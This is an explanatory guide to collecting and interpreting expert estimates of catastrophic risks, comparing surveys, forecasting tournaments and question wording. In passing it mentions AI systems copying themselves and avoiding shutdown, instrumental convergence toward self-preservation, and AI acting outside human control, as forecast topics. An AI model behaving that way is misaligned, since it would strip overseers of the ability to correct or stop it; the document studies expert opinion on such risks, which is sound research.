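# How to gather and judge expert opinion on catastrophic risks when surveys are scarce

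## Why so little is published about what specialists believe

Catastrophic risks are possible events that would kill or ruin a very large number of people, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic, an asteroid impact or a loss of control over advanced AI. Some are also existential risks, meaning they could end humanity or permanently and severely reduce its prospects. Governments, charities and ordinary readers often want to know how likely specialists think such an event is. For many of these risks, no good survey of specialists exists, so people rely on small polls, interviews, open letters, newspaper reports and hearsay.

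Nuclear war is a good example, because the field is old and the stakes are obvious. In the summer of 2024, a reader looking for specialists' views on the chance of a large nuclear war could have found only four polls from the previous three decades, with 11, 79, 50 and 12 experts. Each poll covered a different event: any use of nuclear weapons in combat, a nuclear attack, a conflict deadlier than the Second World War, or the loss of a tenth of the world's population. In October 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large systematic survey, with forecasts from 110 specialists.

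### Judgement in place of a record

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, call this the frequentist notion of probability, in which the number describes how often something has happened. A large nuclear war has never happened, so a specialist who puts its chance at 5% is giving a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly that person believes it will happen. At 5%, they expect it as strongly as they would expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of twenty. Two well-informed people can give different numbers for the same event without either miscalculating, but both should still give reasons that others can challenge, and revise their numbers when new evidence comes in.

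Counting past events can mislead even where a record exists. Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a size that strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, or about once in 250 years, and a record that covers one century. The chance that the record contains no impacts is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%, and anyone who relied on that empty record would set the risk too low. For an event that leaves no survivors, the record is always empty because nobody could consult it after the event.

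Models also depend on judgement. Beard and colleagues describe two attempts to estimate the chance that laboratory research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure, but their answers differ by a factor of more than ten million, entirely because the analysts chose different inputs.

Much of the literature rests on opinion. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the number depended at least partly on the opinion of the author or someone else, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

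Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting specialists to state their judgements, usually as probabilities. Beard and colleagues rated versions of it, along with other methods, from very low to high on several criteria. One person's unaided opinion scored low to medium for rigour and very low for its handling of uncertainty. Polls that average the answers did somewhat better, although respondents often fill them in at conferences, where colleagues influence one another. Procedures in which panel members see each other's reasons and then revise their numbers scored higher on rigour but low on accessibility, meaning how feasible the method is for a small research group. These ratings are the reviewers' own informal judgements and deserve some caution, but the pattern is believable. It partly explains why so little is published, since few groups can carry out the better methods.

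### What exists for each risk

AI is the exception to the general scarcity. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list nine surveys of AI experts between 2009 and 2019, before their own two in 2022 and 2023. Müller and Bostrom conducted one of the nine, which they reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They had noticed that some people feared machine intelligence within decades while others dismissed it as science fiction, and wanted to know "what the distribution of opinions actually is". More polls have followed. The Council on Foreign Relations reported on one in July 2026, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, although its respondents were specialists in foreign policy rather than AI.

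A few sources on nuclear war add to the polls already mentioned. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a pilot study that compared skilled forecasters with subject experts. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), the Managing the Atom Project's announcement of a Harvard talk, lists formal models, scenario studies and wargames as other ways to study the risk, each with its limits. The 2022 poll with 12 nuclear experts was part of a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters about several catastrophic risks.

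For the remaining risks, the table relies on the review by Beard and colleagues, so it includes nothing newer than 2020.

| Risk | Kind of public evidence on expert opinion | Position as of |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A few small polls; one larger survey, by Williams and colleagues; a pilot study and a tournament that include professional-standard forecasters | 2025 |
| Pandemics | Second-hand account of unpublished interviews; otherwise mostly models and extrapolation from past outbreaks | 2020 |
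| AI | Repeated surveys, some with thousands of respondents; a standing panel; open letters, staff surveys and interviews | 2026 |
| Climate tipping points | Structured elicitation on ice sheets and sea level; single authors' judgements; adapted climate models | 2020 |
| Asteroids and volcanoes | Single authors' judgements on asteroids; otherwise astronomical models and the geological record | 2020 |

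Beard and colleagues write in their review that many volcanologists think one widely quoted estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is pessimistic. This may well be right, but they cite no poll of volcanologists, so readers can't tell how many hold this view.

### Where the scarcity comes from

Some of these fields are small, their members work in ministries, universities, laboratories and think tanks in many countries, and nobody keeps a list of them. A proper survey starts from such a list, called a sampling frame, and draws the people it will ask from it. Without one, the organisers cannot tell what share of the field has answered. AI research has a usable frame because its members publish in a few well-known places. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys by the research group AI Impacts, that for the 2023 round the team wrote to every author from six leading venues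 whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people.

Williams and colleagues had nothing like that for nuclear policy. They advertised through professional networks, searched staff pages and the author lists of reports, and asked candidates to suggest others. They emailed 514 people and probably reached more through the advertisements, though the number is unknown. Very few participants were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, regions central to several of the conflicts in the questionnaire.

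Secrecy and employment terms probably also limit what is published. Many of the people closest to nuclear weapons or to unreleased AI models work under rules that restrict what they may say in public. The size of the effect is hard to establish because the evidence would have to come from those same people. An employer can survey staff whom an outside pollster cannot reach, but it also decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish. In October 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of its own staff and of US adults. The four key findings concern AI's capabilities, productivity and jobs, and none of them is an estimate of catastrophic risk.

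Many specialists would rather not give a number. Williams and colleagues describe the nuclear community as "cautious in assigning probabilities" to unlikely catastrophes, and find this understandable because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Beard and colleagues describe a stronger example from infectious disease, in which the researcher David Manheim asked experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed to other natural catastrophes, challenged them to give a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and had them think through the properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time. The interviews produced useful answers and a fair amount of agreement, but the experts refused to let Manheim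 quote them because they thought that even discussing the subject could harm their reputations. As of the 2020 review, the work was unpublished.

Some estimates exist but are kept private. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecast of nuclear war from superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts), but Beard and colleagues could cite it only as non-public data.

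Money is another obstacle. Grace mentions paying respondents about $100,000, at $50 each for some 2,000 people, and the chore of sending the money through many countries' banks. The nuclear survey was far smaller but took each person much longer, with the median expert spending around seven and a half hours on it. Its 151 participants received $525 on average, or roughly $79,000 in total, not counting prizes or the organisers' time. Beard and colleagues suspect that audiences respond at least as well to overconfident results from a small pool of "experts" as to a careful survey that reports its uncertainty. If they are right, a group with a tight budget has little reason to pay for the careful survey.

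Repeated requests may also tire the specialists worth asking, though the evidence for survey fatigue is indirect. Grace reports that 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 4% in a later survey of AI researchers that was similar in size and recruitment. Fatigue would explain such low rates, but so would full inboxes or lack of interest. The length of the invitation lists may also matter, since Grace cites an older analysis in which surveys with longer lists tended to get lower response rates.

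Finally, results can take a long time to come out. AI Impacts collected the answers to its 2023 survey in October of that year. The preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), appeared quickly, in January 2024, but the journal version did not follow until October 2025, two years after the survey.

The next round, which AI Impacts ran in 2024, has gone worse. In July 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked for anything more recent than the 2022 and 2023 data, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Her FAQ of 31 October 2025 still listed them as "coming soon", and in January 2026 that FAQ was the newest post on the AI Impacts blog. A brief search in early December 2026 turned up no published results, almost two years after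 the end of the survey year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field from April 2026, therefore still relies on the 2023 round for its newest figures from this series. Those figures show what researchers thought three years ago, and the field has changed enormously since.

### What people use instead

A structured panel is the nearest thing to a survey. *Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who give probabilities repeatedly over three years. Because the same people keep answering, readers can see how opinions change, which a single poll can't show. But the organisers choose the members, so the panel's median is not the profession's. A badly framed question also spoils every answer to it. This happened with LEAP when a critic who writes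 as titotal found an error in the framing of one question, and the institute revised its report.

Informal polls are cheaper but much easier to misread. They use an informal sample, meaning people who were easy to reach rather than people drawn at random from a list of the whole group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at the start of an event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably severe in the 40–60% range. The median AI researcher had said 5% in answer to a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap to the audience's self-selection, differences between the two populations, changes in the wording and answer format, and more than two years of AI progress. The poll was a good record of opinion in that room but would have been a very poor guide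 to opinion among AI researchers.

Interviews are better for learning why experts hold their views than for estimating how many hold them. For Chatham House's *How AI could change the world* (2026), the think tank's magazine asked six experts about regulation, jobs and misunderstandings of the technology. Six people can raise arguments that a multiple-choice form would miss, but nobody should turn their answers into a percentage. Williams and colleagues used interviews more modestly, to prepare a survey. They first interviewed 13 nuclear specialists to find the questions on which experts were likely to disagree, then wrote the survey around those questions.

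An open letter does not show why other people did not sign it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter shows that at least that many insiders were willing to back the request publicly, which an anonymous poll could not establish. It does not show what share of employees agree, since some may not have signed because they objected, feared for their jobs or never saw it. Signing a policy request also does not commit anyone to a particular probability of catastrophe.

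Press accounts are mostly useful for finding the sources behind them. A headline such as *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) is evidence about the people named in the story. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That finding is about policy, and researchers who agree on it may still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. The next step is to find the survey itself and check who gave which answers.

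Personal impressions come last, but they are often the only evidence about a closed community. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a friendly surface over "fear and dread bordering on panic" at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for a few hundred AI researchers, executives, activists and politicians. An observer can notice early a mood that people would not report on a survey form. But Pariser was only one visitor, the attendees had chosen to be there, and a description of dread cannot be converted into a number. An account like this is a good reason to ask some of those people directly.

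## Choosing whose judgement to ask for

In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Either number could appear in an article as "what experts think", although one is about eight times the other. Anyone who collects opinions about a catastrophic risk has to decide whose opinions to collect, and that choice can easily matter more than the sample size.

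### Four groups worth asking

People who work directly with a hazard, such as AI engineers, virologists who grow live viruses and officers who maintain nuclear missiles, can say from experience how often small things go wrong and which safeguards people skip when they are busy. But their salaries and reputations usually depend on the work continuing, and colleagues who thought it intolerably dangerous may already have left. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that AI researchers' choice of career may pull their estimates of the danger down, while their grasp of the technical difficulties may push them up. Financial interests can also favour alarm, because a company that wants investors to believe its AI will be enormously powerful has some reason to make it sound dangerous.

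People who study the risk itself know the arguments, the near misses and the ways one failure can set off another, which someone who works on a single component may never think about. But many of them entered the field because they were already afraid, and this can skew the group's median estimate a lot. Suppose 1,000 graduates know the same amount about a technology, and 100 of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% while the other 900 put it at 1%. If 30 of the worried graduates and 9 of the others go on to study the risk, 77% of the new field will hold the 20% view. If 10 of the worried graduates and 270 of the others take jobs building the technology, only 4% of the builders will hold it. The median is then 20% in one profession and 1% in the other, though nobody has learned anything since graduation. Real specialists do learn things, and some enter a field because the evidence for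 the danger is good, but we can't tell from the median alone which of these explanations applies.

Officials who would have to respond to a catastrophe know how quickly their agency makes decisions, who has the legal authority to make them, and what is in the stockpile. Some have also seen secret information. But they often know the technology only second-hand, and they may find it awkward to predict that their own institution would fail.

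Forecasters with a proven record are good at turning evidence into probabilities, and they usually have no career at stake in the answer. Their record comes mostly from political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar notes little evidence that superforecasters stay accurate on technical subjects or over several decades. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on the tournament's early questions. Superforecasters are also a small social group whose members discuss forecasts with one another, so 88 of them may provide fewer than 88 independent opinions.

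### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. Two analysts separately classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements.

The participants had still chosen to apply. In *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, a recruitment call on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisers appealed to people's wish to improve understanding of "topics that could hugely affect many generations to come". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members give high priority to existential risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted a passage from the full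 report saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts therefore differed from the superforecasters in their social circle as well as their knowledge.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main steps of a forecasting exercise. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued again before submitting new individual forecasts. Respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

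Rewarding accuracy was difficult, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and those who come closest score best. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully about other views, but it rewards them for predicting the group's answers, which may be wrong. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well.

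In the AI questions, extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and of catastrophe at 2.13%. The AI specialists, about 30 of whom answered, gave 3% and 12%. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so all four numbers predate most of what people now know about AI. The smallest numbers also shouldn't be treated as very precise, because members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages.

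The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about other risks. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the gap came from differing views of how fragile the world is in general. These totals are easy to confuse with the AI figures. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the tournament's lead researcher recalled the AI extinction medians as 6% and 1%, which are the figures for extinction from any cause.

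### Why discussion changed so few minds

After four months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, neither side had changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people would be. The overestimate looks like a bias. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only when it is much more advanced would make the same forecasts.

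Some participants blamed the format. One commented on the announcement that comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects and that they had wanted to set up calls. Another remembered waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous users. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

Even a better format for debate did little to narrow the disagreement over AI risk. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for eight weeks of background reading and video calls. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe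 by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that AI models could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

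Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant expected that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The institute had picked these people because they disagreed, so they may have been more stubborn than most. Still, an organiser who has chosen a lopsided group should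 not expect discussion to correct the imbalance.

### Leaders in AI safety

The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk full-time. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%.

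This 25% is not comparable with the tournament's 3%, because the summit question covered every cause, not just AI, and included permanent disempowerment, which could leave everybody alive. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. The summit answers are also more than three years newer.

The attendees were also a selected group. A critic pointed out that they largely shared one cluster of views on AI, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk. Like the Harvard poll, the survey describes those who attended rather than AI researchers in general.

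### Do the worried simply know more?

People who trust the higher figures can reply that specialists in a risk worry more because they understand it better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some evidence. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

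Respondents to Field's survey rated their familiarity with several AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Some 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Those who knew less were less worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

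Field's preferred explanation is that some experts are sceptical because they have never come across the arguments. It is just as possible that people who already worry about AI learn the vocabulary as a result. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

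The handful of safety researchers could have produced most of this correlation by themselves. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose they also averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while the others averaged 1.2, and that the standard deviation across the whole sample was 1.3. The correlation would then be about −0.22 even if familiarity were unrelated to agreement within each group.

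Experiments are a better test, but their results are mixed. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no significant effect on opinions. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Opinions did shift at the Harvard event. Of the 15 audience members who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the speaker was a prominent advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, so the newcomers may have responded to persuasion more than to knowledge. Before the talk, the better-informed members of the audience had not been significantly more worried than the rest.

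The 2023 project is the strongest evidence against attributing the disagreement to ignorance. After a median of 80 hours' work, the sceptics understood the concerned group's case and still put the risk near 0.1%. Unfamiliarity probably explains why some experts are unconcerned, especially those who have never looked into the subject, but it can't explain the gap between well-informed people.

### National security practitioners

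Much less is known about officials. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners and experts, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The survey's sponsor and partner, the Future of Life Institute, hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The think tank's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, but this supporter has a strong position on the subject.

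The team sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. Of those who answered, 87% had worked for the US government, some at very senior levels. The researchers acknowledge that people who consider AI an important policy issue are probably over-represented.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Most respondents therefore thought this unlikely, but at the launch Tkeshelashvili called them "very confident" that it would happen, as Mauro (2026) records in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

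According to the report's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But that majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Many of the others did not name an acceptable level.

Practitioners are more useful on matters closer to their own work. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose the speed of response, and several complained that the government could not test AI systems independently of the companies selling them. They have less first-hand knowledge of biological weapons. About two-thirds thought AI was already raising the risk of these weapons or would within a few years. Melissa Hopkins, a health security specialist quoted by Mauro, was surprised to find more agreement among them than among people who build biological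 AI models or have laboratory experience. The practitioners may know more about attackers but less about how hard the laboratory work is.

The table sets these results side by side. No two of the three surveys used the same outcome.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 29 AI specialists | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
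| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| 30 AI specialists | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 12% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25% |
| National security practitioners | April to July 2026 | AI kills over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance |

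### Choosing a group for each part of the question

No group knows everything needed to answer a question such as "how likely is an AI catastrophe?", so it is better to break the risk into smaller questions and ask the people who know most about each one. The invented example below is about a pandemic that starts in a laboratory in the next ten years. It compares answers from groups matched to each question with answers from pandemic-risk researchers who answer every question.

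| Sub-question | Best group to ask | Their median | Risk researchers' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a laboratory worker catch a dangerous virus? | Laboratory and biosafety staff | 30% | 50% |
| If so, will it spread outside the laboratory? | Researchers who study outbreaks | 10% | 10% |
| If it spreads, will the authorities fail to contain it? | Public health officials | 20% | 60% |
| All three | | 0.6% | 3% |

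At each step, respondents must assume that the earlier steps have already happened, or their estimates can't be multiplied together. Even then, multiplying medians gives only a rough answer, and it covers only this route to a pandemic. Splitting the question into steps is mainly useful for locating the disagreement. The totals differ by a factor of five, and the containment estimates account for a factor of three. The officials may be overrating their own agencies, or the researchers may be underrating them. Forecasters would be good people to ask about containment, because they can look up how often authorities have contained similar outbreaks.

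The tournament organisers did something similar for AI. In a follow-up questionnaire, they asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. They defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the two groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so differing views about when such AI will arrive explain only a small part of it.

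The organiser should then write down a rule for who belongs to each group before seeing any answers. For the laboratory staff, the rule might require at least three years' work with live viruses in the past ten years. The rules should also cover people who fit two groups, such as a virologist who now advises a health ministry. Two people can apply the rules separately, with a third to settle disagreements, as the tournament organisers did.

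Without a fixed rule, an organiser can too easily find a reason to prefer the group whose answer they like. For extinction from AI by 2100, someone could quote the AI specialists' 3%. They could also argue that the best judges are the specialists who scored in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring, and quote 0.24%, although that group has only five members. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. All three choices sound reasonable, yet the highest figure is 34 times the lowest. If the rule turns out to be poor, the organiser can still change it, but should publish the results under both versions.

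## Wording the question

The wording of a question can change the answers far more than the choice of respondents does. A usable question specifies the event, how bad it must be to count, a date, the conditions to assume and the form of the answer. If any of these is missing, respondents will each supply their own version. Before the 2022 tournament, its organisers found that earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to human extinction. Ezra Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2024 interview that his team then spent about six months on definitions, and that the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to three pages.

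### Repairing a vague question

Suppose someone begins by asking virologists, "Are you worried about a pandemic?" Each new version of the question in the table fixes a fault in the one above it.

| Version | What is still wrong |
|---|---|
| Are you worried about a pandemic? | Worry mixes how likely the event seems with how bad it would be |
| Will there be another pandemic? | Nearly everyone can say yes, because the mild influenza of 2009 counted as one |
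| Will a pandemic kill at least 10 million people? | There is no date, and nobody knows whose count of deaths applies |
| Will a pandemic that starts between 2027 and 2036 kill at least 10 million people within three years, by the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths? | Some people will leave out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks |
| The same, with "from any origin, allowing for whatever you expect governments to do" | People can still answer "probably not" |
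| The same, beginning "What is the probability, in per cent, that..." | Usable |

The source of the death count matters. Countries have reported about seven million deaths from COVID-19, but estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normal for the period, are at least twice as high. If a question sets a threshold of 10 million deaths but names no source, two virologists could disagree about whether COVID-19 meets it.

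Changing the threshold or the date changes the answer even if the respondent's beliefs stay the same. A virologist might think each year brings a 3% chance of a new pandemic that kills at least a million people, a 1% chance of one that kills at least 10 million, and a 0.1% chance of one that kills at least 100 million. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one such pandemic in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

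| Deaths | 2027 to 2036 | 2027 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 26% | 90% |
| At least 10 million | 9.6% | 52% |
| At least 100 million | 1.0% | 7.1% |

A journalist could truthfully report this one person's view as 1% or as 90%.

The threshold for harm also makes a large difference in real surveys. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was only 5% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

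A precise definition sometimes excludes events that seem relevant. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. But if the institute counted anything similar, nobody could score the forecasts fairly.

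Numbers are also safer than words. Rodriguez remarks that "AI risk is high" could mean 2% to one person and 40% to another, and that it makes her think of 80%. Even people who use such phrases professionally disagree about what they mean. According to *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022), a study of probability words in several languages, the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent found that 23 intelligence officers attached different values to expressions common in their own reports.

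### Percentages or "1 in X"

The format in which people must write a number affects the number they give. In a study published in 2023, Karger and his colleagues surveyed 912 college graduates through the online platform Prolific. When asked for percentages, respondents gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a median 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

The researchers then went back to the same group with ten examples of events whose probabilities are known, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time they asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a drop by a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

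The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. In follow-up work they removed the smallest examples, and Karger says several people chose the smallest one left. Those people may have had no particular probability in mind and just wanted to say that extinction was extremely unlikely.

People who think percentages inflate small risks can make the same point about the first set of answers. Karger suspects that people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because few events in daily life are that rare. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about human extinction from AI. When asked whether she meant a 0% chance, she said more like 15%.

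The choice of response options can sway specialists too. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, asked 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists, how likely each of eight invented psychiatric patients was to harm someone within three years. One group answered on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The other had extra options at the low end, such as 1 in 1,000 and 2%, and a single option for everything above 40%. The average answer was 41% on the first scale and 19% on the second. Some of that drop may come from combining all the high probabilities into one option. But the two groups ranked the patients in almost the same order, and each judged about a third of them dangerous. The clinicians seem to have treated the options as steps from low to high and paid little attention to the actual numbers. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment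 and Risk Communication*, found the same effect with summaries of real cases, and asking for frequencies did not remove it. If specialists in catastrophic risk behave similarly, their ranking of several risks deserves more trust than the probabilities they give.

Some critics apply this worry to the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median researcher gives a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI. They suggest that people who write 5% may mean something like one in a million. Grace replies that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which would be even stranger ways to express a tiny chance. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had also had more time to notice if their percentages were absurd, yet they gave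 similar or slightly higher numbers than those who had not. Grace adds that, as far as she knows, the "1 in X" result has appeared only once.

This is a good answer to the claim that 5% is a tiny number rounded up, but a weaker one to the possibility that people pick 5% because it looks suitably low, much as the clinicians picked a step on the scale. Still, the clinicians' averages differed by a factor of about two, so that experiment gives no reason to think that AI researchers are wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The obvious test would be to try the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters, which Karger's team had not done as of the 2024 interview.

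The tiny answers are not clearly more sensible. At a steady rate, a chance of 1 in 15 million between 2022 and 2100 amounts to one extinction in more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. Few respondents are likely to have meant this. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a more general reason for suspicion: a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in 15 million but has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong.

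The format also affects how readers perceive the results. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found in experiments that people perceived a given risk as higher when it was shown as "1 in x" than as a percentage. This might explain part of Karger's result. If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than 0.1%, someone who wants to express a slight risk will choose a much larger x.

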